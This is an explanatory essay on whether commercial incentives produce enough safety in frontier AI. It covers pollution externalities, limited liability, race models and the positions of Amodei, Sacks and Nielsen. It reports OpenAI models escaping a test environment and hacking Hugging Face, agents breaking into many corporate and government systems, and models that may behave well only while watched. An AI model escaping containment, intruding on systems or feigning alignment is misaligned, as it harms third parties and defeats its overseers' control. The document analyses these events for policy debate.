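# Regulating commercial AI development and the limits of market incentives for safety

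## What is the disagreement about?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies that build them. Those companies compete for customers and investment, and people inside and outside them disagree about whether anyone under that pressure can be careful enough with such a powerful technology. One camp expects customers, courts and competition to do the most to make companies careful. Another would let companies build the technology but have governments change the speed and direction of its development, much as they have with polluting industries. A third camp thinks commercial incentives cannot produce all the safety the technology needs, and some in it conclude that companies should not build the most powerful systems.

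### Who builds it, and with whose money

Universities and government laboratories play a small part. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University, industry produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025. Developers in the United States produced 50 such models and developers in China 30. At the very top the field narrows to a handful of American companies: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, then Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI together take 86% of what businesses spend on connecting language models to their own software, by an estimate from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that appears in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). (Menlo has money in Anthropic, so the figure deserves a little caution.)

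Customers supply part of the money. Usage-based fees made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and much of that revenue comes from computer programming, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club*. But sales do not yet cover costs. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $17 billion and had an operating loss of $567 million, while OpenAI took in $10 billion and lost $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

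Investors fill the gap. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI, which is still private, is on course to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

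Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can easily stop selling or raising money. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing capacity and the buildings and power behind it. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, more than the $68 billion Anthropic would bring in from four more quarters like the last one. Its revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, but the contracts only make sense if that growth continues. OpenAI is already having trouble raising money. In September it sought $30 billion from investors; by December it was struggling to close a round of up to $20 billion at a lower valuation and had postponed its stock market listing to 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report.

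The effect of this pressure on safety is not straightforward. Lucas Wyland Walter, a software entrepreneur whom Observer interviewed about the listing, thinks responsible development has commercial value because businesses need systems they can trust. He also thinks Anthropic must not fall too far behind while being more cautious. Shareholders also have limited control. Under the structure that Anthropic proposed for its listing, the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board. But investors who cannot outvote the founders can still decline to buy shares the company issues later.

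### A factory upstream of a fishery

Economists usually illustrate what can go wrong here with pollution. Suppose a dye factory stands upstream of a fishery. The factory earns $100 from the first tonne of dye it makes in a day, $80 from the second, then $60, $40 and $20, and nothing from a sixth. The waste from each tonne kills $50 worth of fish. The factory's owner, who does not own the fish, makes five tonnes and earns $300, while the fishery loses $250.

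The dead fish are an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the transaction that causes it. The factory and the dye buyers agreed to their deal, but the fishery had no say in it. The *social optimum* is the best choice counting everyone's costs and benefits, which here is three tonnes. The fourth tonne earns the factory $40 but costs the fishery $50, so together they are poorer. Producing three tonnes is better than producing none because the factory earns $240, while the fishery loses $150 worth of fish.

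A government can get the factory down to three tonnes with a *price instrument*, which puts a charge on the harmful activity, or with a *quantity instrument*, which caps or forbids it. Economists call a charge equal to the harm, here $50 a tonne, a *Pigouvian tax*, after the economist Arthur Pigou. An owner who has to pay it will choose to stop at three tonnes. Under a cap, the government orders the owner to stop there. Liability law works like a charge paid after the harm is done. If the fishery can sue for its $50 a tonne and win, an owner who expects the lawsuit will also stop at three.

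A tax and a cap have the same effect on the river if the government's estimates are right, but different effects if they are wrong. Suppose every tonne earns the factory $20 more than the government believed. The factory now makes four tonnes under the tax but still makes three under the cap. The tax gives the better result if the fourth tonne kills another $50 worth of fish, as each earlier tonne did, but the cap is much better if the fourth tonne wipes out the whole stock.

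AI companies can also harm third parties. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to store and share code. Hugging Face had no part in the test. The damage was small. AI can also benefit people who don't pay for it. When a model helps to find a new treatment, researchers everywhere can build on the discovery without paying the developer. AI has a social optimum, as the river does, but nobody can calculate it as in the fishery example, because nobody has a trustworthy figure for how much harm a much more capable model might cause or how likely that harm is.

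Governments have acted anyway. Earlier in 2026 the US government used a very blunt quantity instrument when it blocked the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, citing national security. Both companies complied voluntarily until the government reversed its decision, according to AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026).

### From pausing to pacing

The public argument about speed goes back to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. The leading companies did not pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that the idea "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about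 the dangers of strong ones.

On 28 July 2026, a week after the Hugging Face disclosure, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed the next big letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing* means limiting how fast AI capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The signatories wrote that every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that pacing would require.

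News coverage tended to describe the employees' open letter as a demand for a slowdown, as in the headline of Gold (2026), *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, read it more accurately as a request to prepare to slow development, but not to slow it yet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign, but he said in an interview published the same day that the industry might have to pace itself, provided it could do so without collusion or *regulatory capture*, in which rules come to serve the firms they should restrain.

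In September Amodei wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Rivals backed the call within days. Altman agreed and promised to let independent evaluators work inside OpenAI. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also agreed, but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public. Holding capabilities back is a much weaker commitment, and it would do little about a model that escapes during testing. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, recounted that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, while President Donald Trump rejected the slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

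### Three positions

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, answered Amodei and Altman with "go ahead" in a post on X on 13 September 2026 (reproduced in Townhall, 2026). Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI set the pace of the whole field, so they can slow down whenever they like without permission. He added that they have good business reasons to do so, because courts could hold them liable for enormous sums if their products enabled a serious cyberattack, and customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably.

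In the river analogy, Sacks can accept that the waste kills fish and still argue that the factory already pays for the damage through lawsuits and lost sales. Sacks also left open the possibility of later regulation, writing that a voluntary slowdown would leave room for a more intelligent conversation about it. But Sacks rejected a government approval process that would replace product liability, and the suggestion that companies must wait for such a process before they act.

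Amodei trusts these companies' incentives less. On this account, commercial competition can set off a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts corners because the others do. Anthropic has tried to start an opposite race by showing that careful practices attract recruits and customers, so that rivals copy them. Amodei still believes in that strategy but no longer thinks it is enough without help, and wants legislation that would introduce outside testing and limits on the speed of development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic has also taken up Sacks's invitation in a small way, delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei runs one of the companies that such laws would govern, and critics, including Sacks, suspect a bid for regulatory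 capture. That is a reason to examine the proposals closely, but it does not settle whether they are right.

*Which Future?* (2026), a talk that the researcher Michael Nielsen gave at the Astera Institute in January and published in February, argues that market incentives cannot supply the safety that very powerful AI will require. Nielsen defines *market-supplied safety* as the safety that companies provide because it serves their commercial interest, and expects it to be inadequate where harms take years to show or affect third parties, as with polluted waterways. In Nielsen's view, something outside the market has to supply the rest. Nielsen acknowledges having no programme for this, and does not say that companies must stop.

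Others go further. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", which Casar presented as the alternative to Amodei's November plan, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

Amodei and Nielsen therefore both think, unlike Sacks, that the market will produce too little safety if left to itself. They disagree about where the danger comes from. Amodei thinks the size of the risk depends heavily on choices that developers make, such as how carefully they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, and on how societies govern them. If so, rules that change those choices can remove most of the risk. Nielsen thinks much of the danger lies in the knowledge that AI will uncover, which other people can misuse however well the original developer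 behaved. A tax or a lawsuit has to target someone responsible for the harm. If the harm comes from the progress of a whole field, there may be no such party, and correcting each company's incentives will leave part of the problem unsolved.

### Three separate questions

People on every side tend to conflate three questions: whether markets fail, meaning that companies pursuing their own interests produce outcomes that fall short of the social optimum; whether regulators can do better; and who should own the development of frontier AI. Answering one does not settle the others, and much of the disagreement comes from assuming that it does.

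Answering the first question does not settle the second. The dye factory pollutes too much, but a regulator might not improve matters. The regulator may have no idea what the fish are worth, or may take advice mainly from the factory. The factory may also move to a country with no rules and pollute the same sea from there. Someone can grant that AI companies underinvest in safety and still oppose a licensing law on these grounds. The complaint about regulatory capture in Sacks's post is an objection of this kind, because it concerns what rules would do in practice and would have force even if the market were failing badly. People make the reverse mistake just as often, when they treat evidence that one proposed law would protect the big companies as evidence that lawsuits and customers make those companies act safely.

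Who should own AI development is a further question. Amodei and Nielsen both think the market fails. Amodei thinks public rules can help and would leave development to companies, while Nielsen regards law and policy as only a small part of the remedy and leaves open who should build the systems. A ban such as Casar's would prohibit a certain kind of system for everyone rather than hand it to a public body.

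A public body would have no shareholders to satisfy, but it could still rush or make mistakes. Nielsen's talk opens with an example of such a mistake, though Nielsen uses it to make a different point. In 1954 the United States government tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would stay inert. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation, and historians still dispute how many it killed.

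## How much safety does the market supply by itself?

Most companies make their products reasonably safe even without new laws, because dangerous products cost them money. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out the standard economic reasoning. If buyers know how risky each product is, they refuse the worst ones or pay less for them. A company that expects to stay in business for decades also wants to protect its reputation, and injured customers can sue it. In a well-functioning market where everyone knew the risks, companies would spend the socially optimal amount on safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, doubted that AI would come close to this ideal, but the reasoning does describe part of the industry.

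### Selling reliability

In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where it quickly picked up racial slurs from users and began denying the Holocaust. Nielsen thinks the embarrassment helped push OpenAI and Anthropic to develop techniques that suppress such behaviour, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. This is a clear case of the market supplying safety, since no law required the fixes and companies paid for them because customers and journalists dislike offensive chatbots. The result depends on who the customers are. Nielsen notes that the developers of Grok, xAI's model, use similar techniques but tune them differently, perhaps because Musk wants to attract users who think of themselves as edgier.

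Sacks's post in Townhall applies the same reasoning to today's models, calling it "simply good business" to trade some raw power for reliability. This is plausible for the customers who bring in most of the revenue. A business that pays for a coding model may discover the same day that the model has deleted the wrong files, and can then switch to a competitor.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and the main staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan, makes a more general version of the argument about *alignment*, the work of making an AI system reliably hold to the values its developers intend. According to *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, a critical reply by alont, Ball thinks alignment is more like a car's engine than its airbags, because a model that does what people want is a better product. If Ball is right, companies will pay for alignment as they pay for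 any other improvement.

Amodei's "race to the top" relies on recruits as well as customers. Many people have joined Anthropic because of a particular careful practice, and Amodei asks each of them to name that practice to the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that once a few recruits have done this, other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect, and rivals can copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

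This is believable, since skilled researchers are scarce and every company wants them. But competition for researchers can only spread practices that outsiders can see. A recruit can compare two companies' published policies, but not how carefully their staff checked a model the week before release. Amodei is also judging Anthropic's own strategy. He concedes that the leading company has the most power to raise other companies' standards, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He calls the opposing race to the bottom "very real" too.

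### A chatbot for travel agencies

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much safety ordinary profit-seeking produces when one company trains a model and other companies build products on it. For example, five competing travel agencies might want an AI provider's model to answer customers' questions. The chatbot saves each agency money, but it occasionally makes a mistake, such as giving wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency loses customers or pays a fine. Safety training makes mistakes rarer, with diminishing returns.

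The provider first chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency separately over the fee for using the model. Each agency next decides how much safety training to add with its own data. Finally, the agencies compete for customers. Everyone looks ahead, so the analysis starts at the last stage and works backwards.

As an invented example, suppose an agency's chatbot is trained on n thousand examples, its mistakes cost the agency $900,000/n, and each thousand examples costs $9,000. The tenth thousand saves the agency $10,000, so it is worth buying. The eleventh would save only about $8,200, so the agency stops at ten thousand. If the provider has already done training worth four thousand examples to the agency, the agency adds only six thousand. In Tsoy's notation, the target total is (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where λ is the price of training, b is the size of the accident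 costs that training can reduce, β is how quickly training reduces them, and A is how much profit an agency loses when its costs rise.

Competition works through A. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can win customers from the other four. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole. Suppose the agencies' trips are halfway between unrelated and identical on Tsoy's scale. Each agency then has 2.3 times the incentive to invest in safety that it would have if all five acted together. Competition raises each agency's total from about 6,500 examples to 10,000. If we also count what travellers gain from cheaper trips, the best number is about 10,350, so competition gets the agencies most of the way there.

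More competition is not always better. As more agencies enter the market, each sells less and gains less from reducing its mistakes, so it sets a lower safety target. But if many agencies sell nearly identical trips, they can spend more on safety than is worthwhile by this measure, because each is trying to take the others' customers.

The provider, by contrast, can do training once that helps all five agencies. Suppose $30,000 of training would save each agency from buying a thousand examples, for a total saving of $45,000. The industry would come out $15,000 ahead. But the provider earns money only through its fees, and it has to pay for the training before it bargains over them. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, the fees rise by half the saving, or $22,500. The provider would lose $7,500, so it does not do the training. The agencies would together be willing to pay more, but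 nobody negotiates for all five.

In this example the chatbots end up just as safe because each agency fills the gap itself, but five companies wastefully pay for the same work. Safety falls short when the provider should have gone beyond the agencies' own target, since no agency will make up that difference.

Tsoy also finds that moving part of the agencies' existing liability for accidents to the provider makes no difference to safety, because the provider recovers the money through higher fees. Adding liability that nobody had before does increase investment, as long as training can prevent most of the accidents. This matters for Sacks's argument because the total liability for an accident has more effect than how it is divided between the companies.

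All this concerns everyday errors. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and the main measure of welfare leaves out harm to consumers that no company pays for. No provider in the model can lose by being late to market, though fear of losing that way is a large part of the worry about frontier AI. Tsoy does show that companies can have good commercial reasons to prevent everyday errors, such as wrong advice about a cancelled holiday, even when nobody forces them to.

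### Harm that customers never see

Nielsen would expect markets to do well with the travel chatbot, because the harm is quick, visible and expensive for the business that bought the model. Nielsen's main success story is aviation, where deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years. After several fatal accidents with the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet, the manufacturer strengthened the cabin. Nielsen once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single change they would make if they could make any. They said they would turn the seats to face backwards, which would be very slightly safer but which passengers hate. If that is the biggest improvement left, airlines have already done a great deal to make flying safer.

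But aviation is a poor example of what markets do alone. Governments certify airliners, investigate crashes and ground unsafe planes. Nielsen cites Boeing's billions in losses over the 737 MAX as a sign that the system works, but regulators grounded that plane, and much of the cost came from the grounding. Passengers couldn't have evaluated the safety of its software themselves, and Askell and colleagues use aviation software as an example of this problem. They argue that drug companies, which gain a lot from being first, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers have made failures expensive in established industries. So some of the safety that Nielsen credits to the market probably comes from regulation and liability.

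Nielsen expects the market's effect to be weaker for AI, partly because many dangers will stay hidden inside models for a long time. Nielsen also worries about knowledge that other people can misuse. One example is Evo 2, a biology model that the Arc Institute trained on about 128,000 genomes. To prevent misuse, its developers left out viruses that infect humans and other organisms with complex cells, and the model is very bad at generating human viruses. But anyone can download Evo 2, and Nielsen thinks it would be easy to undo the precaution with further training. Gene therapy companies have a strong commercial reason to do so, because they need viruses that can enter human cells and evade the immune system. These customers would want the safeguard removed, and the people whom an engineered virus might infect have no part in the sale.

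People often fail to prevent such harm even when they dislike it. *Adam Smith meets AI doomers*, an essay by a free-market economist, explains this with a bakery. Everyone in the neighbourhood might prefer quiet bakeries, but one loaf makes no noticeable difference to the noise, so each customer buys the noisy bakery's cheaper bread. Neighbours can still negotiate over a noisy bakery, but dealing with smoke over a whole city takes a government, and global pollution takes many governments. The economist thinks AI is harder still, because people disagree about whether the danger is real and when it would arrive. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister, argued in a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026) that existing institutions will spend too little on preventing extinction, partly because future generations can't buy or sell anything today.

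A company also can't respond sensibly to even the best incentives if it doesn't know what its own models can do or have done. Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that neural networks are so hard to interpret that developers might release something dangerous by mistake. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) describes Reuters reporting that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which by then had contacted the FBI.

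Ball's comparison with an engine also has a weakness here. Drivers can tell whether an engine works. As alont points out, customers can also see whether a model follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests, so companies have good reason to work on both. But nobody can yet prove that a model shares its developers' goals and isn't just behaving well while people are watching. Companies may therefore sell models that only seem aligned, and may be fooled themselves. Ball could reply that daily use exposes many hidden faults, which developers can then fix. That is a fair answer as long as people can recover from the first serious failure.

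### The most a company can lose

Ball does not expect the market to handle everything. In *2023*, an essay from 2026 despite its title, Ball writes that some malicious uses of AI might well be catastrophic. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes Ball's simple explanation of why companies will do too little to prevent them. Suppose Anthropic releases a model and someone uses it in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Even if the victims sued and won the company's entire worth, which Ball put at $800 billion, they would be $4.2 trillion short. *Limited liability* means that a company cannot pay more than it is worth, however large the harm.

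Suppose some precaution would cut the chance of the attack from 1% to 0.5%. On average, it would save society half a percent of $5 trillion, or $25 billion. It would save the company at most half a percent of $800 billion, or $4 billion. A company that cares only about money will buy the precaution if it costs $3 billion. It won't if the precaution costs between $4 billion and $25 billion, although society would be better off. At a cost of $10 billion, for example, the precaution would leave society $15 billion better off.

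A more valuable company has more to lose. Khomyn's *Anthropic's record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights the growing risks*, written before the listing, gave the company's expected value as up to $2 trillion. At that price the precaution would be worth $10 billion to the company, still well short of $25 billion. These figures also overstate how well the courts work, because they assume that victims can prove the company was responsible, when a judge might blame only the attacker.

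Baker tries to measure how much the gap matters. In Baker's version, the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, and the company ignores damages above $400 billion because it would already be bankrupt, so society expects to lose $500 million and the company $40 million. (The $400 billion seems too low. Shareholders who lose a company worth $800 billion have lost $800 billion, whatever bankrupted it.) Baker then assumes that the first dollars spent on safety reduce the risk the most. The company chooses to spend $13.3 million, which removes about three-quarters of the risk. The best amount for society is $35.2 million, which removes about 98%.

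Baker's numbers are invented, but they suggest that limited liability weakens a company's incentive for safety less than people often claim. The company still has a lot to lose and may take the cheap precautions without prompting. But it skips the more expensive ones, and in Baker's example that leaves more than ten times as much risk as society should accept.

An executive's personal loss in a global catastrophe is similarly limited to their own life, while they might become extremely rich if things go well. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) concludes that people could have an incentive to deploy a system even if they knew it might cause human extinction.

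These calculations assume that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues make the same assumption in much of their analysis but don't believe it. They call it a kind of worst case, because the other motives of people at AI companies nearly always favour safety. We can partly check how much those motives influence companies when acting on them costs money.

### After the break-ins

In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia, according to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). If customers punish unpredictable models as severely as Sacks thinks, the companies' sales should have suffered. Yet Anthropic's revenue was still growing very fast in the third quarter, when the Hugging Face story broke. Some customers may have left OpenAI for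 Anthropic, which would be a form of market discipline, but such fast growth is hard to reconcile with customers abandoning frontier AI in general.

Investors bought Anthropic's shares in record amounts even though the company warned in its prospectus that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity". Perhaps they thought the danger was remote. They also have limited liability, so they can't lose more than they paid for the shares.

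Investors have responded to some of the risk. Shares in the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike more than doubled in six months, partly because investors feared AI-enabled hacking, according to Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse*. That usefully rewards a company for selling protection, but it doesn't penalise the developers who create the danger. CSIS's *Who Pays?* describes how share prices also fall when companies disclose cyberattacks, briefly after small attacks and for longer after major ones. But the victim's shareholders usually bear that loss. Insurers could in principle charge careless developers more, but an industry body has instead issued a template for excluding damage caused by generative AI from many kinds of claim. Hindustan Times explains that insurers have too little evidence to know what to charge.

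Investors with broad holdings ought to be more worried. About 44% of an S&P 500 index fund now depends on how well AI does, according to CNA's *Anthropic’s record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights growing risks* (2026), a longer version of Khomyn's commentary. The fund's investors also own many of the companies that a huge cyberattack would hit, so they should want precautions that Anthropic's own balance sheet would not justify. But a fund can do little to secure those precautions when Anthropic's founders hold most of the votes. Khomyn adds that disclosing a risk helps only investors who can price it and choose to avoid it, and thinks they can do neither here.

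Courts have had little chance to rule on AI companies' liability. In the Hugging Face case, the known theft was fairly harmless, consisting of answers to a test of hacking skills. Porcaro wrote soon afterwards that nobody had settled who should pay when a model goes wrong. Companies have so far had to guess how a court would treat claims against them, though Sacks may be right that a truly damaging attack would expose a company to enormous ones.

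The best evidence for Sacks's view is that companies have slowed down. OpenAI announced in September that it would pause training of its most advanced models because of safety concerns, and Anthropic has since delayed a model. But politicians were also threatening the companies with new laws, and the government had already blocked some of their releases. It's hard to tell how much of the companies' caution was due to pressure from customers.

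Some AI companies do too little to prevent misuse. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism, told the Harvard Gazette that good tools already exist for protecting closed models, which people can use only through the developer. A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor users. Casper says it isn't especially hard to make a model very secure against misuse by doing all of this. Yet some closed models still have weak safeguards, and Casper expects most of the threat of a major attack to come from those models and from open-weight models, which anyone can download and are much harder to protect. If Casper is right about the tools, developers of closed models with weak safeguards mainly lack a strong enough incentive to use them.

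### Money and published promises

Investor pressure could be part of the explanation. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, argues that to earn a return on that money, frontier companies will have to outpace competitors and keep customers from moving to cheaper open-weight models. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, point out that people who feared careless corporate development founded both OpenAI and Anthropic, and argue that market incentives then turned both into companies that put investors ahead of the public.

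In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport calls OpenAI's behaviour in the Hugging Face case negligent and suspects that the company may have wanted a good test result before its stock market listing. But after talking to people connected to the companies, Newport blames their belief in a grand technological future more than money. We can't check those conversations, but if Newport is right, better financial incentives would solve only part of the problem, and a charity or government laboratory whose staff shared that belief might be just as reckless.

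Anthropic has at least once put a principle ahead of a customer. In early 2026 it clashed with the US Department of War over limits on how the military could use its models, a dispute Ball discussed in an interview with the online magazine Persuasion. Anthropic kept its limits and lost Pentagon business. This supports Amodei's claim that the company will sometimes give up revenue for its mission. But a very large customer punished Anthropic for its restraint, which is evidence against the idea that customers always reward it.

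The companies' published safety frameworks, which say what dangerous abilities each developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them, provide a longer record. Andrew Maynard, who studies the risks of new technologies, thinks the companies are surprisingly diligent about mapping risks. But his essay *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Future of Being Human) also finds that their frameworks diverge, and looks at how companies choose which risks to prioritise.

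Some companies have become stricter about safety. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger security and misuse protections to its Claude Opus 4 model before it had established that the model needed them. That September Google DeepMind extended its Frontier Safety Framework to cover models that might manipulate people or resist human control.

Companies have been less willing to bind themselves to rules that could put them behind competitors. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it did so publicly. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a promise to stop training more powerful models if it lacked adequate protections. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful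 would set the pace.

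## When does competition push companies past a safe pace?

Anthropic's argument for dropping its promise rests on a claim about how rivals behave in a race, and researchers have been building small mathematical models of such a race since at least 2013. Each model specifies who the players are, what each can choose and what each stands to gain or lose. Researchers then look for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The models differ on some basic questions, including whether more competitors make the race more dangerous and whether it helps companies to know how far their rivals have got. In all of them, sensible players with no ill intent can end up taking risks that they all dislike.

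### The first team to finish

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI, which it assumes would be so powerful that only the first would matter. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI turns out harmless. A team scores 1 if it wins and its AI is harmless, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team's score is in between, and is lower the more the teams dislike each other.

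Suppose two teams are complete enemies, so each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. Each team's skill is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and neither team knows its own skill or the other's. Both then choose a safety level of 1/2, because at that level a slight cut in safety would raise a team's chance of winning by the same proportion as it lowers the chance that its victory avoids disaster. This leaves a 50% chance of disaster.

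Once the teams can see each other's skill, the weaker team will accept almost any risk for a chance to win, because it gets nothing by losing. The stronger team can only be sure of winning if it cuts its safety level to match its lead in skill, because then the rival cannot overtake it even by abandoning safety. The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds. Armstrong and colleagues found it surprising that information about rivals makes the race more dangerous, but here the leader mostly uses that information to work out how much safety it has to give up.

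Adding more teams also lowers safety. With ten hostile teams that don't know anyone's skill, including their own, the safety level falls from 1/2 to 1/10. Reducing hostility raises safety a great deal. If each team valued a rival's safe victory at half a point instead of nothing, two uninformed teams would both choose complete safety. So the attitudes of AI company heads toward each other may matter as much as their views of the risk.

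This is a very simple race. Each team chooses once, cannot respond to what the others do, and wins everything or nothing.

### A prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

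A firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, competition reduces safety so much that achieving AGI has a negative expected value, yet firms keep racing. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

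Suppose two companies could each launch a powerful new system at a cost of $10 billion. There is a 50% chance that the system works, in which case the company that launched it makes $100 billion and the other makes nothing. There is also a 50% chance that it fails disastrously and costs each company $150 billion. The launcher expects to lose $35 billion, but a company that holds back while its rival launches expects to lose $75 billion. Each company would therefore rather launch the system itself than have its rival launch it, although both would be better off if neither did.

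If the disaster were ten times as costly, the company that launches would expect to lose $710 billion and the company that waits would expect to lose $750 billion, so launching would still be $40 billion better. The cost of the disaster appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so warnings that the disaster would be worse than people thought make no difference to a company in this position.

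Higher stakes can even make a company more eager to launch. If a company believes its own system has a 40% chance of failing and its rival's has a 50% chance, launching is $65 billion better than waiting in the original example, and $200 billion better if the disaster is ten times as costly. The people most frightened of AI may therefore have the strongest reason to build it first, provided they trust themselves more than their competitors. This closely fits how OpenAI and Anthropic began.

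A penalty that only the launcher pays does not cancel out. In the original example, the launcher would hold back if it had to forfeit more than $80 billion whenever its system failed. The forfeit would have to be $300 billion to make the launcher account for both companies' potential losses. The launcher would need to set this money aside beforehand, because nobody could collect it after a catastrophe, and no company could set aside enough to cover a global one. A smaller forfeit would still discourage some launches. Sharing the prize would also help. If each company received $50 billion from a successful launch by either one, neither would gain by going first.

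The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that the rival will launch an equally dangerous system if the first company does not. If one company's restraint leads the other to wait, or at least to test for longer, that lowers the chance of disaster, and the size of the disaster matters again.

In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model, a firm that convincingly commits itself to more safety and less speed makes its rivals slow down too, and every firm may end up better off. Making the commitment convincing is difficult because a company can abandon a published promise when competition gets harder, as Anthropic did.

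Consolidation also reduces the danger in some cases, since firms with fewer competitors feel less pressure to outrun each other. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number and more dangerous when there are more. A limit on computing power could therefore lead firms to cut back on safety in an industry with only a few of them. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and progress. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see a possible role for a cautious public project.

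Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may sincerely want rules for the whole industry, because common rules relieve each of them of the pressure to cut corners. This is a fair answer to people who treat every such request as regulatory capture, but it does not prove them wrong, because a company that only wanted higher profits would also ask for limits on the number of competitors.

### Why two rivals can be worse than ten

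A year earlier, Polborn (2025) had reached almost the opposite conclusion about the number of players. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* describes players who each develop a version of the same technology and decide how tightly to restrict it. A looser version is more powerful, so it is more likely to win the competition that follows. But if any player goes past a hidden limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

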